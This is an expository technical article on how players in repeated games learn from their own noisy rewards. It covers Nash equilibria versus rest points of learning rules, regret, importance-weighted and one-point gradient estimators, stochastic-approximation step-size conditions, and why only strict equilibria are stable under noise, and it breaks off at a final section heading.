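# Learning stable outcomes in games from one's own noisy payoffs

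## What each player sees, and what counts as convergence

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a reward for each player at every combination of actions, so each player's reward depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The theory of learning in games studies where players end up when they repeat the same game many times and adjust their choices by some rule. It assumes much less than textbook analysis, which usually supposes that the players know the whole game and reason their way to an outcome. The idea goes back to John Nash. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) quotes him on players who lack full knowledge of the game but adapt by "accumulating empirical information" about their options.

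In the hardest version of the problem, a player learns only a noisy measurement of its own reward after each round. Radio transmitters that share a frequency are in roughly this position. Whether such players ever reach a stable arrangement depends on the game, the rule they follow, and the definition of "stable".

### One round of play

Write $x_i(t)$ for the action of player $i$ in round $t$. A round then runs as follows.

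1. Every player picks its action without seeing what the others pick.
2. The joint action $x(t) = (x_1(t), \dots, x_N(t))$ fixes a true reward $u_i(x(t))$ for each player.
3. Player $i$ observes $y_i(t) = u_i(x(t)) + M_i(t)$, its true reward plus a random error.
4. Player $i$ feeds its own action and $y_i(t)$ into its learning rule, which produces its choice for the next round.

*Choose Your Battles* (Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos, 2025) applies this protocol to transmitters, among other cases. A transmitter that raises its power gets more of its own packets through but causes more of everyone else's to fail. Suppose its reward is the probability that a packet arrives, currently 0.7. The transmitter sees only a 1 when the receiver acknowledges the packet and a 0 when the packet fails, so the error is +0.3 or −0.7. In the paper's larger model, each transmitter also chooses among several channels,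 each of them a separate game. It cannot see who else has joined its channel or what it would have earned on another.

The usual assumption about the errors has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_i(t) \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = 0, \qquad |M_i(t)| \le \widehat{M}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ is the history up to and including round $t-1$. Given this history, the next error is zero on average, and no error exceeds a fixed size. The errors need not be independent or equally spread out; in the packet example, their spread changes with the success probability. The assumption excludes bias, such as that of a meter that always reads ten per cent high, because averaging cannot remove it. *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) relaxes the size limit for some of its methods, requiring only that the average of $|M|^q$ stay below a constant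 for some $q \ge 2$. This allows unbounded errors, such as Gaussian ones.

### From full payoff vectors down to one noisy number

Many results in this field concern players who see far more than their own reward. When a player has finitely many actions it often holds a mixed strategy, a probability distribution from which it draws an action each round, and this adds a second source of randomness. Even a perfectly measured reward then fluctuates, because the other players are drawing too. The levels of feedback, from richest to poorest, are these:

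| Level | Finitely many actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact vector | The expected reward of every own action against the others' mixed strategies | The exact slope of the player's reward in its own action |
| Noisy vector | What every own action would have earned against the actions the others happened to draw | The slope plus a random error |
| Bandit feedback | The reward of the action taken | The reward at the action taken |
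| Noisy bandit feedback | The same, plus a random error | The same, plus a random error |

Players lose the most information between the second row and the third. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) gives the example of commuters with a navigation app, who can look up how long the other route would have taken. Bidders in online advertising know only what their own bid earned, and must reconstruct the value of the bids they did not make.

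Papers use the term "bandit feedback" to mean different things. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) points out that several studies of games with continuous actions let a player observe the value of the whole strategy profile. In a game with finitely many actions, that value is an average over all the actions the players might have drawn, which is much more informative than the reward from one draw. A convergence result that assumes players observe this average may not hold when they observe only the reward from each draw.

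A related vocabulary describes what a rule may use. A rule is uncoupled if it makes no use of the other players' payoff functions, though it may use their past actions. A reward-only rule does not use those actions either. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) writes such a rule as a function $F_i$ of the player's own history and nothing else:

$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(\{a_i(\tau),\, U_i(a(\tau))\}_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\big),$$

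where $p_i(t)$ is the mixed strategy for round $t$, $a_i$ the player's action and $U_i$ its reward. Other names for the same restriction are "completely uncoupled" and "payoff-based", both of which appear in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013), and "radically uncoupled", the term in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021). To confuse matters, Fiegel and colleagues call a rule simply "uncoupled" when the player cannot see its opponent's actions.

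### Nash equilibrium in two small games

A Nash equilibrium is a choice for every player such that no one gains by changing only its own. In symbols, $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(x_i^*;\, x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i;\, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } x_i,$$

where $x_{-i}^*$ collects the choices of everyone except $i$. Two tables are enough to show the varieties. One player picks the row and the other the column; the first number in each cell is the row player's reward. The first table is a coordination game:

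| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are pure Nash equilibria, meaning that each player puts all its probability on one action. Both are also strict, because a player who deviates alone ends up worse off. A pure equilibrium need not be strict. If the reward at (B, B) were 0 for both players, a player who deviated alone would neither gain nor lose, so (B, B) would still be an equilibrium but not a strict one. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3. Against such an opponent, A earns 2 × 1/3 on average and B earns 1 × 2/3, so the player is indifferent between them and has no reason to change its mix. Mixed equilibria generally involve this indifference, which is why none of them is strict.

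The second table is matching pennies. The row player wins if the coins match, the column player if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell, the loser would do better by switching sides, so there is no pure equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each player plays each side with probability 1/2.

The two tables are examples of two large families of games. In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes its action, a single function $\Phi$ of the joint action changes by exactly as much as that player's reward. In the coordination game, $\Phi$ is the common reward. In a zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, the players' rewards add up to zero in every cell.

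### Rest points, and why they are a different matter

A rest point is a joint choice at which the learning rule, averaged over the noise, makes no change. It depends on both the game and the learning rule, whereas a Nash equilibrium depends only on the game. A rest point is asymptotically stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close and eventually converges to it.

The replicator equation makes the difference visible. It is the continuous-time limit of exponential weights, the best-known form of regularised learning, in which a player adds up the estimated rewards of each action and plays a smoothed best response to the totals. As Cauvin and colleagues write it,

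$$\dot{x}_{ia} = x_{ia}\,[\,v_{ia}(x) - u_i(x)\,],$$

where $x_{ia}$ is the probability that player $i$ gives to action $a$, $v_{ia}(x)$ is what that action earns on average, and $u_i(x)$ is what the player earns overall. Actions that beat the player's average gain probability. But an action with probability zero stays at zero, and an action with probability one earns exactly the average. Every cell of every payoff table is therefore a rest point. That includes (A, B) in the coordination game, where both players earn nothing and either would gain by switching. This rest point is unstable, since the slightest probability on the missing actions sends play away from it.

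Nash equilibria can be unstable too. If the column player plays A slightly more often than at the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, A becomes the row player's better reply. The row player then plays A more often as well, and the two move away from the mixed equilibrium to (A, A).

A stable point of a learning rule need not be an equilibrium of the game, although it often is when the rule has players seek the highest reward. Chandak and colleagues study players who each have a target reward, raising their action when the reward falls short and lowering it when the reward exceeds the target. Take two transmitters with powers between 0 and 10, rewards $x_1/(1 + x_2/2)$ and $x_2/(1 + x_1/2)$, and a target of 1 each. When both use power 2, they earn exactly 1 and stop adjusting, and a short calculation with the derivatives confirms that this point is asymptotically stable. It is not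 a Nash equilibrium, because a transmitter that moved alone from 2 to 3 would earn 1.5. The game's only Nash equilibrium has both at full power, each earning about 1.67. Players following the target rule would not stay there, because both would be above their targets and would turn their power down.

### Where play can end up

Play may settle at a Nash equilibrium, as when both players in the coordination game come to choose A. It may also settle somewhere else, as the two transmitters do. A milder case of this occurs when a learning rule never stops smoothing players' choices. The noisy learners in *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013), for example, can converge only to quantal response equilibria, sometimes with part of the action set dropped. At these equilibria, players favour the better actions but still play the worse ones some of the time.

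Play may also cycle. In matching pennies, this happens when both players respond only to their own rewards, keeping their side after a win and switching after a loss. From (Heads, Heads), the column player switches first, then the row player. They continue to alternate and return to (Heads, Heads) after four rounds.

Cauvin and colleagues study regularised learning in games where play would circle a mixed equilibrium for ever without noise. With random shocks, play moves outward on average. It takes a finite time to leave any region bounded away from the edge of the strategy space, but the average time to return is infinite. If the game has no pure equilibrium, play keeps coming close to one pure strategy or another but never stays near any of them.

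### What a convergence theorem may promise

Claims that players "converge to equilibrium" vary greatly in strength. One difference is whether the claim is about the last iterate, which is the strategy in use now, or the average of all strategies so far. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines a last-iterate rate $f(T)$ as a bound, at every round $T$, on how much any player could gain by deviating. The bound must hold at every round because, if it had to hold only at one round known in advance, the players could run any rule whose averages converge and then play the average at that round. Fiegel and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games with bandit feedback, players who cannot see each other's actions must accept a slower rate for the last iterate than for the average. They also give a practical reason to want last-iterate convergence,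 which is that tables of probabilities are easy to average, but nobody has a clear recipe for averaging strategies that neural networks represent.

Theorems also differ in the strength of their convergence guarantees. Convergence with probability one fails only on noise histories that together have probability zero. Convergence with high probability leaves a small chance of failure, which one can usually shrink by reducing the step size, which is how far one observation moves a strategy. Results are weaker still for rules that never stop experimenting. Play under such a rule does not converge, but when experiments are rare it spends nearly all its time in certain states, called stochastically stable. Chandak and colleagues prove results of both stronger kinds. If some joint action meets everyone's target with a little to spare, players who can send each other an occasional one-bit signal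 reach their targets with probability one. Without the signal, play still converges to some point with probability one, but that point meets the targets only with high probability.

The last difference is where play starts. The coordination game has two strict equilibria, so a rule that holds players at (B, B) cannot also converge to (A, A) from every starting point. Results for such games are local, meaning they cover only play that starts close enough to the equilibrium. Under noise, a local result can rarely hold with probability one. As Giannou and colleagues explain, one unlucky early estimate may throw play out of the neighbourhood, possibly for good. They therefore define stability to mean that, for any tolerated failure probability $\delta$, play that starts close enough stays close and converges with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Global results with probability one require stronger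 assumptions about the game. Mertikopoulos and colleagues obtain them for strictly monotone games, where the players' joint payoff gradients pull any two joint actions closer together and only one equilibrium exists.

### Why low regret does not mean that play settles

Much of the older theory measures a learner by its regret, the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the whole history and what the player did earn:

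$$R_i(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,u_i(a;\, x_{-i}(t)) - u_i(x(t))\,\big].$$

A player has no regret if $R_i(T)/T$ tends to zero or below. Many rules achieve this whatever the opponents do. In a two-player zero-sum game, the rewards the players earn sum to zero in every round, so they cancel when the two players' regrets are added. The summed regret divided by $T$ therefore equals the total amount the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies. Cai and colleagues prove this identity for a wider class of zero-sum games. So if both players' regret per round vanishes, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

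The actual play may not converge even when its averages do. In the four-round cycle of matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time, so the averages are exactly at the equilibrium. Each player earns a total of 0 over the cycle and would have earned the same by playing either action throughout, so regret is also zero. Yet in every round one of the players could gain 2 by switching. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that a less crude rule, noiseless regularised learning in continuous time, has the same problem in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, while regret per unit of time falls as fast as $1/t$, so one cannot tell from regret alone whether a path converges.

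Outside zero-sum games the guarantee is weaker still. Vanishing regret then implies only that the frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, patterns of play from which nobody would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. These patterns can consist entirely of dominated actions. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, give an example with four actions in which A always earns 1/3 more than B, and C always earns 1/3 more than D, whatever the opponent does. Suppose the two players choose (B, B) half the time and (D, D) the other half. Each earns 2/3 per round. A player who switched permanently to A would earn 1 against B and 0 against D, which averages 1/2, and switching to C does no better. Each player's regret is therefore −1/6 per round, better than the no-regret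 standard requires. Boone and Mertikopoulos add that regularised learners, who randomise independently of one another, could not play only these two combinations in the long run, because both would have to switch at the same moment. This follows from how the learners randomise, since the regret bound alone permits the pattern.

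## From a single noisy reward to a direction of change

To improve, a player needs to know how its reward would change if it chose differently, but noisy bandit feedback does not show this. The player can estimate the change by randomising its own choice and relating the reward to the random draw. No other player's action in that round depends on the draw, so any systematic variation of the reward with the draw must be the effect of the player's own choice.

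### Finitely many actions: divide by the probability

A player with finitely many actions can use importance weighting. If it takes action $a$ with probability $p_a$ and observes reward $y$, it records $y/p_a$ as its estimate for $a$ and 0 for every other action:

$$\hat v_a(t) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a(t) = a\}}{p_a(t)}\; y(t).$$

Dividing the observed payoff by the probability of choosing the action compensates, on average, for recording a zero whenever the action isn't tried. If an action pays 0.5 and the player chooses it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 0.5/0.1 = 5 one round in ten and 0 in the other nine. The mean is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the true payoff. The variance is 0.1 × 25 − 0.25 = 2.25, so the standard deviation is 1.5, three times the payoff itself.

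Noise in the reward increases the variance further. If the 0.5 is a packet's success rate and the player sees only a 1 or a 0, the estimate is 10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is still 0.5, but its variance rises to 4.75. In general, the variance is $(u^2 + \sigma^2)/p - u^2$, where $u$ is the action's average reward and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one observed reward, including variance from the other players' draws.

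The formula's value grows without bound as $p$ goes to zero, and learning tends to push the probability of a poor action toward zero. Giannou and colleagues therefore have each player follow its intended mixed strategy with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and pick an action uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no probability falls below 0.05.

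Exploration biases the estimates, because each player measures its rewards against opponents who are also exploring. In the coordination game, an opponent who intends always to play A actually plays it 95 per cent of the time, so the estimate for A averages 1.9 instead of the 2 that the intended strategies would give. Giannou and colleagues show that the bias is of order $\varepsilon$ and the mean square of the estimate is of order $1/\varepsilon$. Feeding these estimates into exponential weights gives the algorithm EXP3, short for exponential weights for exploration and exploitation.

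### Continuous actions: a small random displacement

A transmitter that can set its power anywhere between 0 and 10 has infinitely many options, so it is useful to know the slope of its reward. In *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018) estimate this slope with a method they credit to Spall and to Flaxman and co-authors. The player tosses a coin to choose a sign $s = \pm 1$, plays $x + sr$ instead of $x$, and multiplies the resulting reward by $s/r$.

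Take $u(x) = -(x-1)^2$ at $x = 0$ with $r = 0.1$. After a plus, the player earns −0.81 and its estimate is −8.1. After a minus, it earns −1.21 and the estimate is +12.1. The true slope is 2. One of the two estimates has the wrong sign and the other is six times too large, yet their mean is exactly 2. This works because the mean of the two cases is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{u(x+r)}{r} - \frac{u(x-r)}{r}\right] = \frac{u(x+r) - u(x-r)}{2r},$$

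the ordinary difference quotient. The player never computes it, since it sees only one of the two rewards in any round, but its estimates have that average.

For a quadratic reward the difference quotient equals the slope at any $r$. Other curves produce a bias, and then the choice of $r$ matters. The reward $u(x) = x^3$ has slope 3 at $x = 1$, and the estimates come out as follows, without measurement error:

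| $r$ | Estimate after plus | Estimate after minus | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.75 | −0.25 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 13.31 | −7.29 | 3.01 | 10.3 |
| 0.01 | 103.03 | −97.03 | 3.0001 | 100.03 |

Shrinking $r$ reduces the bias of the estimate but increases its spread. Most of the spread comes from the level of the reward, which the player divides by $r$ even though it is unrelated to the slope. Subtracting a constant from the reward, such as an average of past rewards, removes much of this spread. It leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged because the random sign is equally likely to be plus or minus. Subtracting a constant does not remove measurement error, which still adds $\sigma^2/r^2$ to the variance.

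When an action has $d$ coordinates, the player draws a random direction $z$ of length one, plays $x + rz$ and uses $(d/r)\,y\,z$ as its estimate. Bravo and colleagues bound the estimate's bias by a multiple of $r$ and its mean square by a multiple of $1/r^2$. The mean-square bound grows faster as $r$ shrinks than in the finite case, where the mean square grows only as $1/\varepsilon$.

Part of their bias comes from the edges of the action set. A transmitter at full power 10 cannot test 10.1, so the rule first moves the action slightly towards an interior point. With 5 as that point and $r = 0.1$, the player moves to 9.9 and then tests 9.8 or 10. *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2020) instead draws the displacement from a normal distribution and, if the resulting action falls outside the action set, replaces it with the nearest allowed action.

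Bravo and colleagues reject the obvious improvement of measuring twice and taking the difference, because in a game the other players move between the two measurements and the second one then comes from a different reward function. Mertikopoulos and colleagues describe an exception, a two-round method due to Bervoets and co-authors in which all players first hold their base actions and then all test a displaced one. Its estimates stay bounded as the displacement shrinks, but the players have to agree on which rounds are for testing, and the bound holds only for exact rewards. With noisy rewards, the difference contains two errors, and dividing them by $r$ brings back a variance of order $1/r^2$.

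### Step sizes, and why the noise averages out

Single estimates this poor are usable only if each one moves the player a little. The theory of such updates is called stochastic approximation, and its basic form is

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + \gamma_t\,\big[\,F(x(t)) + b(t) + Z(t)\,\big].$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the step size, $F(x)$ is the average direction of movement when the joint choice is $x$, $b(t)$ is the bias of the estimate, and $Z(t)$ is an error with mean zero given the past. When each player moves up the slope of their own payoff, $F$ is the list of those slopes. In regularised learning, the same update applies to the running totals of estimated rewards.

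The classical conditions on the step size are

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t^2 < \infty.$$

The steps $\gamma_t = 1/t$ satisfy both conditions. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on violate the first because they add up to only 2. A player whose estimates never exceed 1 could then move a distance of at most 2, and might stop well short of a stable outcome. The second condition limits the noise. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the errors together add $\sigma^2 \sum \gamma_t^2$ to the variance of the player's position. With $\gamma_t = 1/t$, the steps after round 100 still add up to infinity, so the player can move any distance, but the errors after that round have a combined standard deviation of only about $0.1\sigma$.

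With bandit feedback the error variance itself grows as exploration shrinks, so the conditions have to tie the two together. For the one-point estimator, Bravo and colleagues require that $\gamma_t$ and $r_t$ both go to zero, that $\sum \gamma_t = \infty$, and that

$$\sum_t \gamma_t r_t < \infty, \qquad \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t^2}{r_t^2} < \infty.$$

The two new sums bound the accumulated bias and variance. With steps of $1/t$ and displacements of $1/t^{1/3}$, both sums become $\sum t^{-4/3}$, which is finite. Displacements of $1/t^{1/2}$ are too small, because the variance sum becomes $\sum 1/t$, which diverges. In a finite game, Giannou and colleagues need only $\sum \gamma_t^2/\varepsilon_t < \infty$ for the variance, so exploration can decrease as $1/t^{1/2}$.

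### The differential equation behind the noise

Add up the step sizes, $\tau_t = \gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_t$, and treat the total as a clock. With steps of $1/t$, one unit on this clock lasts from round 100 to about round 272, and a later unit lasts from round 10,000 to about round 27,200. The average movement within a unit depends only on $F$. The noise does not keep pace, because the player averages over more and more rounds: in the earlier unit the errors have a combined standard deviation of about $0.08\sigma$, in the later one about $0.008\sigma$. In the limit only the average movement is left, and play follows the differential equation

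$$\dot x = F(x).$$

For the single player with reward $-(x-1)^2$, this is $\dot x = 2(1-x)$. Its solution from $x = 0$ is $1 - e^{-2\tau}$, which approaches the best action, 1. For exponential weights in a finite game, the corresponding equation is the replicator equation.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues take the precise meaning of "follows" from Benaïm (1999), in *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*. Let $X(\tau)$ be the path of play on the new clock, and $\Theta_h(x)$ the point that the differential equation reaches from $x$ after time $h$. Then for every window length $T$,

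$$\lim_{\tau \to \infty}\; \sup_{0 \le h \le T} \big\| X(\tau + h) - \Theta_h(X(\tau)) \big\| = 0.$$

The comparison restarts from wherever play is at time $\tau$, so play stays close to some solution over any fixed window but may drift from one solution to another in the long run.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also show that tracking can still work with larger steps than the classical conditions allow. When players use exponential weights and see noisy rewards for all their actions, steps of $1/t^a$ are enough for any $a$ between 0 and 1. With importance weighting, if exploration fades as $1/t^b$, $a$ must be greater than $2b$. With constant steps, the noise never dies out, so play at best hovers around a stable point.

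A standard theorem, which *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) restates for use with bandit feedback, gives conditions under which play that tracks the differential equation converges to a rest point. The two step-size conditions must hold, the errors must be unbiased with finite variance, play must stay in a bounded region, and $F$ must not change too abruptly. The rest point must also be attainable, meaning that at any stage there is some chance that play will later come arbitrarily close to it. Play then converges to the rest point with probability one if the differential equation leads there from everywhere, and with positive probability if the point is only locally asymptotically stable.

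Assuming that the totals stay in a bounded region is restrictive for regularised learning. When one action keeps outperforming another, the gap between their totals grows without limit even as the mixed strategy converges. Mertikopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with a single player who earns $-x$ for an action $x \ge 0$ and plays $x = e^{y}$, where $y$ is its running total. The total falls without limit while the action converges to 0. A theorem about bounded totals does not cover this harmless case. The same thing happens at pure equilibria, so results about them need separate proofs.

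### Linearisation: eigenvalues decide local stability

A small displacement $z = x - x^*$ from a rest point $x^*$, where $F(x^*) = 0$, approximately obeys $\dot z = Jz$. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives of $F$ at $x^*$, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how player $i$'s movement responds to player $j$'s action. A displacement along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes like $e^{\lambda \tau}$. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all small displacements die out and the rest point is asymptotically stable. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the rest point is unstable. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) states the test for players who minimise costs, which reverses the signs.

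The two transmitters with a target reward of 1 make a quick example. They need no slope estimate, because each can use its target minus its observed reward as the direction. So $F_1 = 1 - x_1/(1 + x_2/2)$, and $F_2$ is the same with the players swapped. At the rest point (2, 2) the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues −0.25 and −0.75, both negative, as stability requires. The slow eigenvalue belongs to displacements in which both powers are too high or both too low. Interference then hides part of the excess from each transmitter, and the correction is weaker.

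Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, prove the matching result for noisy play. When all the real parts are negative, play that starts close enough to the point and takes small enough steps converges to it with high probability.

The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game fails the test. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose A. The replicator equation gives

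$$\dot p = p(1-p)(3q-1), \qquad \dot q = q(1-q)(3p-1).$$

At $p = q = 1/3$ the Jacobian has zeros on its diagonal and 2/3 in its off-diagonal entries, so its eigenvalues are +2/3 and −2/3. As before, play moves away from this point if $p$ and $q$ are both above 1/3 or both below it, but it moves back toward the point if one is slightly above 1/3 and the other is equally far below.

When the Jacobian has eigenvalues with a real part of exactly zero, whether players approach the equilibrium, circle it or leave it depends on details of the algorithm that the differential equation does not contain. In Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's version of matching pennies, each player's action is the probability of showing a given side of the coin. When both players follow their slopes, the Jacobian has eigenvalues $\pm 4i$, and solutions of the differential equation circle the equilibrium without approaching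 it. A discrete step of size $\gamma$ follows the tangent to the circle, so it ends farther from the equilibrium, at $\sqrt{1 + 16\gamma^2}$ times the previous distance.

### Why noise drives play off unstable rest points

Without noise, players could still end up at the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game by starting on exactly the right curve. Noise rules this out. Let $z$ be the displacement along the unstable direction, with $\lambda > 0$. Near the rest point,

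$$z(t+1) = (1 + \lambda\gamma_t)\,z(t) + \gamma_t Z(t).$$

Let $G_t$ be the product of the growth factors $1 + \lambda\gamma_s$ over the rounds $s$ before $t$. It grows without bound because the step sizes sum to infinity. Dividing by it gives

$$\frac{z(t)}{G_t} = z(1) + \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \frac{\gamma_s Z(s)}{G_{s+1}}.$$

For $z(t)$ to go to zero, the right-hand side must too, so the weighted sum of all the errors has to cancel the initial displacement exactly. When errors keep arriving in the unstable direction, this happens with probability zero.

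This is a sketch because it ignores the curvature of $F$. Pemantle's *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations* gave a full proof for steps of order $1/t$ when the noise is "sufficiently omnidirectional". Hsieh and colleagues extend the result to unstable cycles, assuming that the errors are bounded and that, in every direction, the average push from the noise stays above some fixed positive amount.

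The condition on directions matters in finite games because there is no noise in the direction of an action that a player never takes. Play can therefore stay at an unstable cell such as (A, B) in the coordination game. The exploration floor prevents this. The condition that errors be bounded excludes the one-point estimator, whose errors grow as $r$ shrinks. Larger errors should, if anything, move play away from an unstable cell sooner, but the theorem of Hsieh and colleagues does not cover that case.

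Noisy learners avoid some rest points that are Nash equilibria, such as the mixed one here. Mazumdar and colleagues prove the same for gradient learning in a sizeable class of continuous games.

### Cycles and competing stable points

Tracking a differential equation helps only if its solutions lead to a useful outcome. In a potential game they do, at least when players follow their slopes. $F$ is then the gradient of the potential $\Phi$, so $\Phi$ rises along every solution until movement stops, and no solution can return to a point it has left. In most other games no such function exists. Mazumdar and colleagues stress that the players' separate slopes need not combine into the gradient of any function, so periodic orbits are possible.

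In general, the theory guarantees only that play converges to an internally chain-transitive set. Roughly, this is a set in which one can get from any point to any other by following the differential equation and making arbitrarily small jumps. Single rest points and cycles are both examples.

Hsieh and colleagues construct a small example. One player picks $x$ to minimise, and the other picks $y$ to maximise,

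$$xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}y^4\right)$$

for a small $\varepsilon > 0$. The players' slopes give $\dot x = -y$ and $\dot y = x + \varepsilon(y - y^3)$, and the only rest point is (0, 0). Half the squared distance from it changes at rate $\varepsilon(y^2 - y^4)$. On a circle of radius $R$, the average of $y^2$ is $R^2/2$ and the average of $y^4$ is $3R^4/8$, so growth and shrinkage balance when $R^2 = 4/3$. Smaller orbits expand and larger ones contract. Play therefore leaves the rest point and settles into a cycle with a radius of about 1.15. Hsieh and colleagues prove that all the methods they study, including one that estimates slopes from single rewards, stay trapped near this cycle with high probability if they start close to it and take small steps. Noise drives play off the unstable point, as the avoidance theorem promises, but not out of its neighbourhood.

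A second example does have a stable rest point, near (0.08, 0.4), but play still tends to miss it because an unstable cycle surrounds it and pushes away paths that approach from outside. With substantial noise, learners are unlikely to reach the point.

There may also be several stable points. If two of them are both attainable, the theorem on attainable points implies that play converges to each with positive probability, and therefore to neither with probability one. Which one it converges to depends on the starting point and on chance in the first rounds.

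Suppose both players in the coordination game start by choosing A with probability 0.4. That is above 1/3, so the differential equation leads to (A, A). But with probability 0.36, both draw B in the first round and earn 1 each. Importance weighting then estimates B's reward as 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. Under exponential weights with a step size of 1, each player's probability of A drops to about 0.11, from where the differential equation leads to (B, B), where each earns half as much as at (A, A). With a step size of 0.1, the same draw lowers the probability only to 0.36, which is still above 1/3. Small early steps therefore help keep players on the side of 1/3 where they started, even when that side leads to (B, B).

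## Finite actions: why only strict equilibria hold under noise

Chance in the first rounds can decide which of the coordination game's two strict equilibria the players reach. Players who use regularised learning are not guaranteed to stay near the game's mixed equilibrium, however close they start. In almost every other finite game, too, only strict equilibria hold under noise.

### The algorithm

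A player who uses regularised learning keeps a score $Y_a$ for each of its $K$ actions. One round has four steps.

1. The player turns its scores into an intended mixed strategy,
$$x(t) = \arg\max_{x}\Big\{\sum_a x_a Y_a(t) - h(x)\Big\}.$$
2. It draws an action with probabilities $p_a(t) = (1-\varepsilon_t)\,x_a(t) + \varepsilon_t/K$, so that every action has some chance.
3. It observes its noisy reward and forms the importance-weighted estimates $\hat v_a(t)$, which are zero for the actions it did not take.
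4. It updates its scores: $Y_a(t+1) = Y_a(t) + \gamma_t\,\hat v_a(t)$.

The function $h$, known as the regulariser, is a penalty for uneven probabilities. Without it, the player would put all its intended probability on whichever action had the highest score, perhaps after a single lucky reward. Exponential weights uses $h(x) = \sum_a x_a \log x_a$, and step 1 then has an explicit solution, the logit choice rule:

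$$x_a = \frac{e^{Y_a}}{\sum_b e^{Y_b}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \log\frac{x_a}{x_b} = Y_a - Y_b.$$

Suppose both players in the coordination game start with all scores at zero, use a constant step size of 0.2 and explore with probability 0.1. Here is one possible run, with the row player's figure first in each cell:

| Round | Actions | Observed rewards | Estimates | Intended probability of A afterwards |
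|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | 2.3, 1.8 | 4.6 for A; 3.6 for A | 0.72, 0.67 |
| 2 | A, B | −0.2, 0.3 | −0.29 for A; 0.87 for B | 0.70, 0.63 |
| 3 | B, B | 0.9, 1.2 | 2.84 for B; 3.16 for B | 0.57, 0.48 |

In round 3 the column player had only a 38 per cent chance of drawing B, so importance weighting raises its reward of 1.2 to an estimate of 3.16. This makes the player lean slightly towards B, although A is the better reply to a row player who chooses A more than half the time. On average, the update in round 4 moves both players towards A.

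### The strictness theorem

Giannou and colleagues proved that in generic games a Nash equilibrium is stochastically asymptotically stable under regularised learning if and only if it is strict. Stochastic asymptotic stability is the high-probability version of stability from the first section. Generic games exclude payoff tables with exact coincidences, such as a version of the coordination game in which (B, B) pays the same as a mismatch.

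The theorem holds both for players who see what every action would have earned and for players who see only their own reward. One might have expected fewer equilibria to survive on poorer information, since a single learner's regret does get worse when it sees less. Here poorer information only tightens the conditions on the step size and exploration. With reward-only feedback, exploration must go to zero, early steps must be small, and

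$$\sum_t \gamma_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t^2}{\varepsilon_t} < \infty, \qquad \sum_t \gamma_t\,\varepsilon_t < \infty.$$

With $\gamma_t$ proportional to $t^{-0.8}$ and $\varepsilon_t = t^{-0.4}$, the steps add up to infinity because 0.8 is below 1. The exponent is $-1.6 + 0.4 = -1.2$ in the second sum and $-0.8 - 0.4 = -1.2$ in the third, so both sums are finite. In general, steps of $t^{-p}$ and exploration of $t^{-q}$ need $p + q > 1$ and $2p - q > 1$. Both can hold only if $p$ exceeds 2/3.

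Giannou and colleagues state the reward-only case for players who measure their own reward exactly, but their conditions concern only the bias and the mean square of the estimates. A bounded measurement error with mean zero adds no bias. It adds a term of order $1/\varepsilon_t$ to the mean square, which already has that order without the error. The same step sizes therefore work with noisy bandit feedback.

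### Why a payoff gap outlasts the noise

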